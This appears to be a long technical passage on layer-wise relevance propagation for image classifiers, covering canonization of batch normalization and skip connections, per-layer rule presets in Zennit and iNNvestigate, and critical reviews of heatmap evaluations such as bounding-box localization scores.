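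When batch normalization follows a linear layer, passing relevance through it unchanged is a reasonable approximation to fusing the two layers. A positive multiplier scales all of a neuron's contributions equally, so z-plus and gamma split the relevance in the same proportions with or without it. If the code leaves biases out of the denominator, the shares are identical to those of the fused layer, and fusing matters only for channels with a negative multiplier. The difference is larger when the normalization comes first. Normalization gives an inactive neuron a nonzero value, so the linear layer assigns it relevance, and passing that relevance back unchanged attributes it to a feature that is absent.

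The worst option is to leave a batch normalization layer without a rule. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, a layer without a rule uses its ordinary gradient, so it multiplies each channel's relevance by that channel's multiplier $\lambda$. A multiplier of 0.1 removes 90% of the relevance, a multiplier of 3 triples it, and a negative multiplier reverses its sign. To pass the relevance through unchanged, the user has to add a rule that does so.

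Normalization that depends on the image needs a separate rule. Local renormalization, which some older networks use, divides each activation by a quantity computed from neighbouring activations, so no fixed set of weights can reproduce it. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) developed a way to propagate relevance through such layers and evaluated it on three image datasets.

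Guillemot and colleagues compared two ways of handling batch normalization, fusing it and passing relevance through it. They used z-plus in the hidden layers and the box rule at the input. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, the heatmaps were almost the same, apart from slightly less relevance inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9. On a network with seven convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, objects stood out from their backgrounds more clearly with fusing, particularly when the background was uneven.

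Guillemot and colleagues judged these results by eye, and counted a heatmap as good if it had red contours on a white background. A person would expect to see that, but the network may have used something else. Fusing also didn't help with their dense networks, where the heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the image with either method. They suspect this is because the digits always appear in the same place.

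Some effects of batch normalization remain however the backward pass is changed. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* points out that centring a channel around zero makes the signs of the next layer's inputs close to random, which moves much of the information about what supports the prediction into the biases. In its experiments, blurring gradient-times-input maps to average out the noise greatly improved localization on VGG-19, but not on a version with batch normalization. Fusing could not have fixed this, because it does not change gradient times input.

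### Where a skip connection rejoins the main path

A ResNet consists of blocks with two paths. The main path runs through two or three convolutional layers, while the skip connection carries the block's input past them. At the end of the block, the network adds the two outputs and applies a ReLU. LRP has to split the relevance of each sum between the two paths. At the block's input, it adds the relevance from both paths, a step that *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* describes as standard.

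The addition in a skip connection is a linear layer with two inputs and weights of 1, so LRP-0 splits the relevance between the inputs in proportion to their values. In PyTorch, the addition is often written as a plain operation rather than a layer, so a library can't attach a rule to it. Zennit's canonizer for ResNets therefore replaces each addition with an explicit sum layer, where Zennit's presets split the relevance in the same way.

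Without this step, each path gets the full relevance, because the gradient of a sum with respect to each of its terms is 1. If the layers inside the blocks conserve relevance, the total doubles at every block. Over the 16 blocks of ResNet50, it grows by a factor of 65,536. Rescaling the heatmap for display hides this growth but doesn't correct the even splits, which ignore how much each path contributed.

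Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compare two ways of splitting. The symmetric split gives each path half. The ratio-based split uses absolute values:

$$R_{\text{skip}} = \frac{|h_{\text{skip}}|}{|h_{\text{skip}}| + |h_{\text{main}}|} R, \qquad R_{\text{main}} = \frac{|h_{\text{main}}|}{|h_{\text{skip}}| + |h_{\text{main}}|} R.$$

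Here $h$ is a path's output. In both versions the two parts add up to $R$, so the split conserves relevance. DynamicLRP also splits relevance at additions by absolute value.

The methods differ most when the main path lowers the activation, which it can do because no ReLU comes between its last convolution and the addition. For example, a skip value of 5 and a main value of −4 add up to 1:

| Split of 1 unit of relevance | Skip connection | Main path |
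|---|---|---|
| Proportional to value (LRP-0) | 5 | −4 |
| Positive contributions only (z-plus) | 1 | 0 |
| Symmetric | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ratio-based | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The proportional split amplifies relevance ninefold in this step. The ratio-based split avoids this, but treats a path that suppressed the feature as support for it. The error grows in the layer below. If the −4 came from contributions of +2 and −6, z-plus gives all 0.44 to the +2. Combining the proportional split with z-plus is no better, since it would give the +2 a relevance of −4. Applying z-plus to the addition as well avoids both errors, but leaves out the suppression.

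Otsuki and colleagues used z-plus in the convolutional, pooling and dense layers of ResNet50 and passed relevance through batch normalization unchanged. On 100 ImageNet images, the total relevance matched the predicted probability at three depths. This confirms that the code is correct, but the symmetric split would pass the same test.

Another test measured how fast the class probability rises as the most relevant pixels appear on a blank image, and how fast it falls as they disappear from the full one. The area under the first curve minus the area under the second was 0.545 on ImageNet, compared with 0.371 for Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights regions using the last convolutional layer. The choice of split made only a small difference. The symmetric split scored 0.517, and both splits scored 0.510 when relevance could not pass through the plain skip connections, which copy their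 input unchanged.

Rounding each heatmap to eight levels, a post-processing step that Otsuki and colleagues use, had a much larger effect. Without it, the score of the version that reached 0.510 fell to 0.376, about the same as Grad-CAM's. Rounding adds no information about which pixels mattered and only creates ties, so the improvement must come from the order in which the test happened to process tied pixels. Much of the method's lead over Grad-CAM may therefore have little to do with how it propagates relevance.

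Some skip connections also shrink the image, usually with a 1 × 1 convolution that moves two positions at a time. The convolution reads only one position in each 2 × 2 square, so the other three get no relevance from the skip path, and a grid can appear in the heatmap. Nyiri and Gibaru attribute most of the artifacts they saw in ResNet heatmaps to enlarging the relevance maps on the way back through these connections. Artifacts also appeared when the relevances of the two paths differed greatly in size, so R-LRP includes a rescaling step.

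EfficientNets have another component that is not a weighted sum. Small side networks called gates multiply each channel by a number between 0 and 1. Pahde and colleagues give all the relevance to the channel and none to the gate, so the heatmap cannot show which parts of the image raised the gate's value.

### Max pooling and average pooling

In max pooling, the winner-takes-all rule gives all the relevance to the largest activation in each block. The ordinary gradient does the same, so Zennit needs no special rule for max pooling. A proportional rule instead shares the relevance among all the activations in the block according to their size. Otsuki and colleagues take this kind of approach by treating max pooling as a linear layer and applying z-plus.

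Suppose a block contains activations of 5, 4.9, 1 and 0. Winner-takes-all gives all the relevance to the first activation, while the proportional rule splits it into 46%, 45%, 9% and 0%. If the second activation rises to 5.1, winner-takes-all moves all the relevance to it, but the proportional shares barely change. Neighbouring inputs to the last pooling layer of VGG-16 are 16 pixels apart in the image, so such a jump can be visible.

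Winner-takes-all follows the computation more closely, since small changes to the other three activations have no effect on the output. But removing the winner would only reduce the output from 5 to 4.9, so it is hard to attribute the 5 to the first activation alone. The proportional rule reflects this redundancy, but it also gives 9% of the relevance to an activation that would not have won even if both larger ones had been halved. This spreads relevance over places that made no difference to the output, which makes the heatmap smoother and less precise.

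Average pooling is simpler because it is a linear layer with equal positive weights. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* treats it as an equivalent convolution. After a ReLU, all its contributions are positive or zero, so LRP-0, gamma and z-plus all give the same proportional shares. Alpha 2 with beta 1 would double the relevance, and the ordinary gradient would give every position an equal share, including inactive ones. Zennit's LRP presets avoid both problems by splitting relevance proportionally, as they do for sums.

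### Heatmap scores with and without canonization

Until 2022, the evidence for canonization came mostly from inspecting heatmaps. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) reported measurable benefits for VGG-16 and ResNet18 with batch normalization. Pahde and colleagues extended the comparison to four pretrained ImageNet models, using 50 randomly chosen classes with up to 640 images each.

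The evaluation covered three methods: Excitation Backprop, Zhang and colleagues' version of z-plus, and two LRP presets. The epsilon-plus preset uses the epsilon rule in dense layers and z-plus in convolutional layers, and the other preset is based on alpha 2 with beta 1. Six metrics measured sparseness, faithfulness (by blurring the most relevant regions), stability (sensitivity to small changes in the image), class-dependence and localization. Two of the six were for localization, and they measured the share of top-ranked pixels and the share of relevance that fall inside the object's bounding box. The table gives three of these metrics for the LRP presets, before and after canonization. Higher is better for the first two, and lower is better for sensitivity.

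| Model and preset | Faithfulness | Relevance in the box | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, alpha 2 beta 1 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| VGG-16, epsilon-plus | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18, alpha 2 beta 1 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| ResNet-18, epsilon-plus | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B0, alpha 2 beta 1 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
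| EfficientNet-B0, epsilon-plus | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121, alpha 2 beta 1 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.28 |
| DenseNet-121, epsilon-plus | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

DenseNet-121 gained the most from canonization. Without it, the model's heatmaps concentrated on small groups of pixels and changed a lot when the image changed slightly. With it, the model's sensitivity under epsilon-plus was about the same as that of the other models. The thresholded ReLU's tendency to assign relevance to absent features evidently did not outweigh the benefits, at least on these metrics.

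For the other three models, localization improved most consistently. Faithfulness hardly changed on VGG-16 and did not change on ResNet-18. All six LRP heatmap types became slightly more sensitive to small changes in the image.

EfficientNet-B0 with alpha 2 and beta 1 is the clear counterexample, because canonization reduced both faithfulness and localization. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this preset does not suit EfficientNets. That may be true of the canonized model, but before canonization the preset was as faithful as epsilon-plus, so canonization seems to have caused the loss. Excitation Backprop also localized worse on this model after canonization. The share of relevance in the box fell from 0.79 to 0.72, although faithfulness rose from 0.24 to 0.27.

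On DenseNet-121, heatmaps for different classes became more alike. For epsilon-plus, their similarity rose from 0.39 to 0.48. Pahde and colleagues explain that heatmaps focusing on the same object naturally resemble each other, and they advise caution with this metric. The higher similarity could equally mean that the heatmaps contain less information about the class.

The size of the gains also depends on how the original models handled these layers. Pahde and colleagues used Zennit, which multiplies relevance by the layer's gradient when a normalization layer has no rule. If their original models ran this way, the experiment shows that canonization is better than leaving the layer without a rule, but not that it is better than passing relevance through unchanged. If the original ResNet and EfficientNet also ran without explicit sum layers, some of the difference comes from the skip connections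 rather than batch normalization.

Canonization also changed the heatmaps of a Relation Network on CLEVR-XAI, a set of questions about artificial scenes in which the relevant objects are known. With z-plus in the hidden layers and the box rule at the input, it increased the share of relevance on the right objects from 0.75 to 0.83 for simple questions and from 0.79 to 0.86 for complex ones, while faithfulness changed by at most 0.01. With Excitation Backprop, which also uses z-plus in the hidden layers, the shares fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and from 0.82 to 0.77. The benefit of canonization can therefore depend on details as small as the rule for the input layer. In a separate search over gamma values for a VGG-13, canonization changed which gamma in the lower layers gave the most faithful heatmaps, so settings tuned on an original network may not suit its canonized version.

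## Recommended presets and the visual evidence for them

Canonization puts the network in a form the rules can handle, but the user still has to choose a rule for each layer. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so choosing between just two rules per layer gives 65,536 combinations. A preset is a named, ready-made composite that reduces this to one choice. Researchers first chose these combinations by looking at heatmaps, and only later measured whether they worked.

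### From one rule to several

The original LRP paper and the work that soon followed it mostly used the same rule in every layer. Deep Taylor decomposition was a partial exception, since from 2015 it had a separate rule for the input layer, but it treated all the hidden layers alike. Kohlbrenner and colleagues point to five publications from 2017 to 2019 that varied the rules by layer, on subjects including age and gender classification and images of tissue samples. They commonly used LRP-0, or epsilon with a tiny constant, in the dense layers, and alpha-beta with an alpha of 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers. For the input layer, they usually used the flat rule or the box rule.

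Applying one rule to every layer had two visible faults. LRP-0 gave speckled maps in deep networks. Alpha-beta gave clean maps that were nearly the same for every class, which is easier to miss because it shows only when maps for different classes are compared, such as those for a dog and a cat in the same image. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) made this comparison systematically on three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. It used the box rule in the first layer and z-plus everywhere else, and explained the three highest-scoring classes for each image as well as randomly chosen ones. Kohlbrenner and colleagues cite this work to support their statement that uniform alpha-beta maps separate classes poorly.

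Composites seemed to fix both faults, and their use spread. But according to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, the practice was based on "humanly observed evidence alone" until they made their measurements.

### The recommendation for VGG-16

The best-known composite comes from a 2019 overview by Montavon and four colleagues. It uses LRP-0 at the top of the network, epsilon in the middle, gamma below that, and the box rule at the pixels. Montavon's tutorial implements it for VGG-16, assigning rules by layer index. The index includes ReLU and pooling layers, so it runs well past 16.

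| Index | Layers with weights | Rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First convolutional layer | Box, from black to white | Pixel values can be negative, and have known limits |
| 1–16 | Next six convolutional layers | Gamma 0.25 | In a deep stack, the effect of a single pixel is hard to determine, so related pixels should share relevance |
| 17–30 | Last six convolutional layers | Epsilon 0.25 | Removes relevance from weak and conflicting signals |
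| 31 and above | Three dense layers | LRP-0 | The function is still simple here, so the map can follow it closely |

The reasons in the last column are mainly those of Samek and colleagues. These reasons explain the order of the rules better than they explain where to switch from one rule to the next. For example, they don't imply that the switch from gamma to epsilon should come after the seventh convolutional layer instead of the fifth or the ninth. Samek and colleagues say only that they have observed epsilon to work well in the upper convolutional layers.

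They also give a theoretical reason. Epsilon and gamma compare the activations with a closer reference point than LRP-0 does, although for gamma the difference can be small. In the earlier example with pixels of 0.6 and 0.2, the reference point is 0.63 away from the input for LRP-0, 0.51 for an epsilon of 0.25, and 0.60 for a gamma of 0.25.

Two details of the code matter for reproducing the composite. The 0.25 in the epsilon rule is the scaled stabilizer described earlier, not a fixed constant. The code also replaces each max-pooling layer with average pooling in the backward pass and applies the surrounding layers' rule to it.

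The tutorial, which is the standard reference implementation, has a smaller version of the composite for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. All three of its weight layers are dense, so the choice of rule depends on a layer's position, not its type. Montavon describes four rules for these three layers: LRP-0 at the top, then epsilon of 0.1, then gamma of 0.1, and the box rule at the pixels. The code as printed applies epsilon in the top layer, gamma in the middle layer and the box rule in the first, and never uses its LRP-0 setting. This has no visible effect because only one output carries relevance, so epsilon only scales the whole map.

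### One castle, several heatmaps

The main visual evidence for the recommendation comes from heatmaps of a castle photograph. In the 2019 overview, Montavon and his colleagues compared the composite map with three uniform ones. They judged the LRP-0 map too noisy and complicated, with too little focus on the castle. The epsilon map kept a few real features of the castle but was too sparse to read easily. The gamma map was fuller and easier to read, but it also spread to unrelated things such as a lamp post. The composite map covered the castle without these faults. Montavon says the tutorial's version highlights the castle's outline in red and shows a traffic sign and a roof on the left in blue, as evidence against "castle".

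Noise and sparseness affect how easy a map is to read, which a viewer can judge by looking at it. Highlighting the lamp post is a mistake only if the lamp post did not raise the castle score, and a viewer cannot tell that from the map. The network may have learned that castles in photographs tend to stand near street lamps. Painting over the lamp post and running the network again would test this.

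Bermúdez Schettino made a narrower comparison on the same photograph. He first used LRP-0 in every layer, then switched only the pixel layer to the box rule. The noise fell significantly, and he considered the heatmap clearly better with the box rule.

The two maps share the same relevance in every layer above the pixels, because only the last step of the backward pass differs. If LRP-0 produced noise in the upper layers, that noise is still there when the box rule is applied. The box rule distributes each neuron's relevance over a 3 × 3 patch in positive proportions, so neighbouring red and blue values partly cancel. Some of the improvement is therefore smoothing. A smoother map is easier to read, but it does not show that the underlying relevance is more accurate. The same caution applies to any composite with box or flat at the input.

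### Presets in software

Two libraries, iNNvestigate for Keras and Zennit for PyTorch, provide composites as named presets. These presets assign rules by layer type, and four of them come in matching pairs.

| Zennit | iNNvestigate | First layer | Other convolutional layers | Dense layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | Preset A | Z-plus | Z-plus | Epsilon |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | Preset A flat | Flat | Z-plus | Epsilon |
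| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | Preset B | Alpha 2, beta 1 | Alpha 2, beta 1 | Epsilon |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | Preset B flat | Flat | Alpha 2, beta 1 | Epsilon |
| EpsilonGammaBox | None | Box | Gamma | Epsilon |

(The table assumes that the first layer is convolutional.)

Zennit's default gamma is 0.25, and its default epsilon is 0.000001, which is so small that the "Epsilon" rule in these presets is practically the same as LRP-0. Zennit's tutorial on image classifiers uses EpsilonPlusFlat, which needs no parameters set.

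EpsilonGammaBox uses the same rules as the 2019 tutorial's recommended composite but applies them differently. On VGG-16, it applies gamma to 12 convolutional layers, while the tutorial applies gamma to six and a strong epsilon to the other six. The tutorial also treats max pooling as average pooling, whereas Zennit gives all the relevance to the largest activation. None of Zennit's five presets changes rules partway through the convolutional layers, so a user who wants the tutorial's composite has to assign the rules by layer name. The documentation describes a class for this, and a stabilizer that scales with the input sums.

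Users of EpsilonGammaBox must also supply the limits for the box rule. Zennit's example uses −3 and 3 for random inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 0.3% of such values, or roughly eight of the 3,072 in the example image, lie outside those limits. This is harmless in a demonstration, but real images need properly normalized limits.

A preset's name doesn't always identify the rules used. In Zennit, users can put their own rule assignments ahead of a preset's, and the first assignment that matches a layer applies. One example in the documentation starts from EpsilonGammaBox, but uses flat in the first layer and z-plus in the dense layers, and passes relevance through batch normalization unchanged. Only the gamma rule in the remaining convolutional layers comes from the original preset. If a paper reports only "EpsilonGammaBox", the name could refer to either version.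 The value of gamma also needs reporting. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* calls 0.25 the common choice for this kind of composite and finds that the results are highly sensitive to gamma.

Bermúdez Schettino lists another composite for VGG-16, which he credits to a 2022 paper by Eberle and colleagues. It uses only the gamma rule above the pixel layer, with a gamma that shrinks towards the output. The last column gives each rule's limit on amplification, which is $(2+\gamma)/\gamma$ for the gamma rule.

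| Index | Rule | Limit on amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Box | 1 |
| 2–10 | Gamma 0.5 | 5 |
| 11–17 | Gamma 0.25 | 9 |
| 18–24 | Gamma 0.1 | 21 |
| 25–31 | Gamma 0, the same as LRP-0 | None |

The scheme is strictest in the lower layers and leaves negative evidence intact near the output. Index 31 is the first dense layer in the tutorial's numbering, so the last two dense layers presumably also use LRP-0. Bermúdez Schettino considers the scheme a simpler alternative to the tutorial's composite because it requires choosing a single number per layer instead of a rule.

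Sources also disagree about where the gamma rule belongs. The 2019 recommendation is to use it in the lower layers, but Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy of July 2026 assigns it to the upper ones. The disagreement may be mostly about terminology. Bermúdez Schettino's text calls the pixel layer the upper layer and the layers next to the output the lower ones, yet his table of recommendations keeps the opposite labels, with LRP-0 for "upper" layers and gamma for "lower" ones. Someone who applied the text's definitions to the table would use LRP-0 near the pixels and gamma near the output, where it weakens the negative evidence that separates one class from another. Identifying layers by index or name avoids this problem.

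### A cat and a dog in one picture

The picture of a cat and a dog that Kohlbrenner and colleagues used to show the weakness of LRP-0 is more informative than the castle picture, which shows only one class. They used seven methods to explain two classes in the cat and dog picture, "Tiger Cat" and "Bernese Mountain Dog".

Four of the methods treat every layer the same way: LRP-0, alpha-beta with an alpha of 1 (z-plus), and two alternatives to LRP, Guided Backprop and Pattern Attribution. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as it moves backward through the network, and Pattern Attribution estimates from data which part of a neuron's input carries information. Each of the four highlighted much the same areas whichever class the researchers asked about. The other three maps came from composites and did change with the class. In these, red marked the named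 animal and blue marked evidence against it.

Comparing the panels also helps locate where class information is lost. The composites use LRP-0, or an epsilon so small that it makes no difference, in the dense layers, so the relevance reaching the top of the convolutional layers is practically the same as in the uniform LRP-0 map. Because the LRP-0 map still looks alike for cat and dog, the class information must be lost in the convolutional layers, where gradient shattering turns the relevance into speckle. Uniform z-plus is stable in those layers, and the composite that uses it only there does separate the animals, so uniform z-plus must lose the class information in the dense layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that alpha-beta loses the object when it is applied in the upper layers. These comparisons support the presets' use of different rules in different layers better than the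 castle picture does, because the maps share rules in some layers and differ in others.

The network can separate the classes even though its training images had one label each, so no label ever indicated that a picture could contain both a cat and a dog. Kohlbrenner and colleagues interpret the blue areas as a sign that it has nevertheless learned that a dog is not a cat. Training a softmax classifier encourages this, since any increase in one class's probability reduces the combined probability of the others.

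### Flat-rule depth as a control of scale

The three composite maps in the picture differ in which layers use the flat rule: none in the first, the three lowest convolutional layers in the second, and the whole convolutional stack, including the pooling layers, in the third. For "Tiger Cat", the first map highlights the pattern of the fur, while the third shows a coarse patch over the region where the cat is.

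Each additional flat layer blurs the map further, so the architecture of VGG-16 determines how coarse the result is. The figures below give how far a single neuron's relevance spreads by the time it reaches the pixels. They ignore the edges of the image and assume that pooling layers within the flat part also split relevance equally.

| Layers with the flat rule | Area that one neuron's relevance can reach | Standard deviation of the spread |
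|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 3 × 3 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
| Three lowest convolutional layers | 10 × 10 pixels | 2.1 pixels |
| All convolutional and pooling layers | 212 × 212 pixels | 28 pixels |

In the last case, each neuron's relevance becomes a soft blob that could cover a cat's head in the 224-pixel-wide image. The convolutional stack ends in a grid of 7 × 7 positions, and the flat rule ignores which of the 512 features at a position held the relevance. The heatmap is therefore a blurred display of only 49 numbers, computed by the rules in the dense layers.

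Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that this map closely resembles Class Activation Mapping, an older method that takes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer and enlarges it to image size. LRP replaces the enlargement with the flat rule and, unlike Class Activation Mapping, can naturally show negative relevance.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues credit this control over scale to the 2016 paper on decomposition depth by Bach, Binder and colleagues. They report that it was later used to compare networks of different depths, whose fine-grained maps would otherwise differ in texture for reasons unrelated to the decision, and to make maps easier to read in the work on tissue samples.

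The best depth for the flat rule therefore depends on the question. A coarse map of 49 numbers may be enough to show whether a classifier uses the animal or the background, but it cannot show whether the classifier uses stripes or ears. A map with 28 pixels of blur can also hide a flaw, because it would not show a small watermark next to the cat as a separate object.

### What looking can establish

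You can see some faults in a heatmap without knowing what the network used. A heatmap with a few enormous values, a regular grid, or the same pattern for every class is faulty or useless for the purpose. Extreme settings can also be visible. In tests on three recent networks, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* found that faithfulness was lower when beta was too high or gamma too low, and its example heatmaps also look worse when gamma is too low.

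Judging whether a map is correct is much harder than judging whether it looks good. Kohlbrenner and colleagues say that the composite maps match an "intuitive expectation" of where relevance should go, provided that the model bases its predictions on an understanding of objects. Viewers usually cannot check that condition, and people often use LRP precisely because they doubt it. With the classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag, for example, a person who preferred whichever rule put the most relevance on the horse would have rejected the correct explanation.

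This objection applies less to the two-class picture, which is judged by whether two maps differ rather than whether they match what the viewer expects. But a difference does not, on its own, show that the maps reflect the network's computation. A program that ignored the network and found the cats and dogs itself would also give different maps for the two classes, each on the right animal.

The visual evidence also comes from few images. The castle is a single example, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues show six that they chose themselves, including a zebra with an elephant and two pictures that pair sunglasses with a tie. Plotting settings can also hide faults such as the patches that Bermúdez Schettino found. For instance, a color scale that clips large values can make a few extreme pixels look like ordinary ones.

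A heatmap is more useful as evidence when it leads to a testable prediction. The digit maps in Montavon's tutorial show two red horizontal bars in the empty space beside a 3. He suggests that if those pixels were different, the 3 would probably turn into an 8. Anyone can test this by filling in the bars and checking whether the network changes its answer, though the tutorial doesn't report doing so.

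### A preset carried into brain recordings

Presets make it easy to use LRP in fields they weren't designed for. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues, 2021) used one on electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Forty-eight typically developing participants and 40 with autism looked at photographs of faces. For each participant, the researchers trained a convolutional network to tell from the EEG whether the face was happy, sad, angry or afraid. The input resembled an image, with 30 electrodes along one side and 752 time points, covering about one and a half seconds, along the other.

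They chose iNNvestigate's preset B after also trying preset A, which they left out because it was "less significant" on their data. They don't explain what this means. If it means that preset A showed weaker differences between the two groups, they chose preset B because it gave the more striking result, which is a poor reason to trust it. Preset B was the only method in the study whose maps differed significantly between the groups.

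Mayor-Torres and colleagues tested the methods quantitatively. They removed the parts of the signal that each method marked as relevant, retrained the network, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from random removal. For preset B, the difference was significant at one of the thresholds in both groups, and at a second threshold in the autistic group only. They did not test preset A this way, so the results cannot justify choosing one preset over the other. They recommended a method unrelated to LRP, a squared and averaged gradient, because it is the easiest to implement.

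The network also differs from the image classifiers behind the presets in its first-layer filters, which span 100 time points (200 milliseconds) and 10 electrodes (a third of the total). The text describes preset B, but the figures are labelled "LRP-B flat". If the flat rule was used, it spread each first-layer neuron's relevance evenly over that whole span. On VGG-16, the same rule blurs the map by only about a pixel. The larger blur here could affect both the scalp maps and the comparison of the groups, which the researchers made in overlapping half-second windows.

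The dense layer also causes a problem because its sigmoid neurons have a positive output even when their input sum is negative. For example, a neuron that receives contributions of +2 and −3 has an input sum of −1 and an output of 0.27. The epsilon rule divides the contributions by −1, which flips their signs. If the neuron supports the prediction, the +2 that raised its output therefore gets negative relevance, and the −3 that lowered it gets positive relevance. A ReLU neuron with the same inputs would output 0 and have no relevance to pass on.

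## Tests against object bounding boxes

Many photo collections come with bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn by people around the objects. A simple numerical test of a heatmap is to measure how much of its relevance lies inside the box. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used this test for the first quantitative comparison of composites with uniform rules, presented at a conference in 2020.

### Networks, images and scores

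The first of their two networks was CaffeNet, an older classifier with five convolutional and three dense layers. They tested it on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, where one image can have several labels, such as "person" and "horse". They made a heatmap for every class present in each image, about 15,000 in all. The second network was VGG-16, which they tested on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each of which has one label. They always explained the true class, even if the network had predicted a different class.

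The composites followed the usual pattern of LRP-0 in the dense layers and alpha-beta, with an alpha of 1 or 2, in the convolutional layers. Each came with and without the flat rule in the first layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues scored the heatmaps with two formulas:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$ is the positive relevance inside the box, $R_{\text{tot}}$ is all the positive relevance in the image, and $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image in pixels. The score $\mu$ is the share of positive relevance inside the box. The weighted score $\mu_w$ compares the density of positive relevance in the box with its density in the whole image. A map that spreads relevance evenly always has a weighted score of 1.

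A box that covers 10% of the image and holds 30% of the positive relevance has a weighted score of 3. A box that covers 80% cannot score above 1.25, even if it holds all the positive relevance. Small objects therefore strongly influence the average weighted score. Kohlbrenner and colleagues wanted this emphasis because small objects are harder to locate.

### Whether relevance belongs inside the box

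Both scores count positive relevance outside the box as a mistake, which is right only if the network ignored the background. Kohlbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that neither dataset is free of contextual bias, and that their networks learned to categorize images, not to locate objects. In a preliminary check, they filled either the box or everything outside it with the dataset's mean colour and measured how much the logit of the true class changed. Hiding the object consistently lowered the logit more than hiding the background. The difference was clearest for small objects, even though hiding a small object changes far fewer pixels than hiding its background.

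If a network passes the check, it is reasonable to expect a lot of relevance on the object, on average. But the network may still use the background, and it may treat individual images differently. For example, a network that gets 70% of its evidence for "cow" from the animal and 30% from the grass would probably pass. A heatmap with 90% of its relevance on the cow would then score higher than the correct one, which would have 70% there.

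Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, make the same objection to localization scores in general, although Samek also co-wrote the bounding-box test. They cite earlier findings that image classifiers can miss a cow on a beach, or report sheep in a green, hilly landscape that contains none. They conclude that object localization is not a reliable way to evaluate explanations of ImageNet classifiers.

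*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) measures background use in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, based on class predictions at separate positions in the image. For sea slugs, the background produced the correct class in 58% of cases when the animal was visible and in 88% when it was hidden. This increase is among the 20 largest of any class, so it is not typical. But it points to a weakness in the blanking check, because the network may rely more on the background once the object is hidden. If the animal and its surroundings are each enough for the prediction, hiding either one barely lowers the logit, so the check understates the importance of both.

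### The scores

The table gives the results of Kohlbrenner and colleagues. "Share" is the unweighted score. Guided Backprop is the modified gradient method from their picture of a cat and a dog.

| Method | VOC, weighted | VOC, share | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha 2, flat | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, alpha 2 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
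| Composite, alpha 1, flat | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, alpha 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Uniform alpha 2 | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| Uniform alpha 1 (z-plus) | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Uniform LRP-0 | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| Relevance spread evenly | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

On Pascal VOC, all four composites clearly beat every uniform rule on both scores. On ImageNet, the best composite leads by much less, and the composites with an alpha of 1 tie with uniform alpha 2 on the weighted score. On the unweighted share, three of the four composites do worse than uniform z-plus, and the best one is barely ahead of Guided Backprop.

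Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly and consistently outperform the other methods, and that using a composite matters more than tuning its parameters. The Pascal VOC results support both conclusions, but the ImageNet results support them only weakly. On ImageNet, switching from uniform alpha 2 to the matching composite raises the weighted score by about 0.10, while changing alpha from 1 to 2 in the composite with the flat rule raises it by about 0.20.

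### Which layers the gains come from

The composite with an alpha of 1 and no flat rule differs from uniform z-plus only in the dense layers, and from uniform LRP-0 only in the convolutional layers. Comparing their three scores therefore shows how much each half of the composite contributes, as comparing the cat and dog heatmaps did. An evenly spread map scores 1, so the table gives each rule's gain above 1 as a percentage of the composite's gain.

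| Change to the composite | Gain kept, Pascal VOC | Gain kept, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Z-plus in the dense layers too | 29% | 86% |
| LRP-0 in the convolutional layers too | 68% | 49% |

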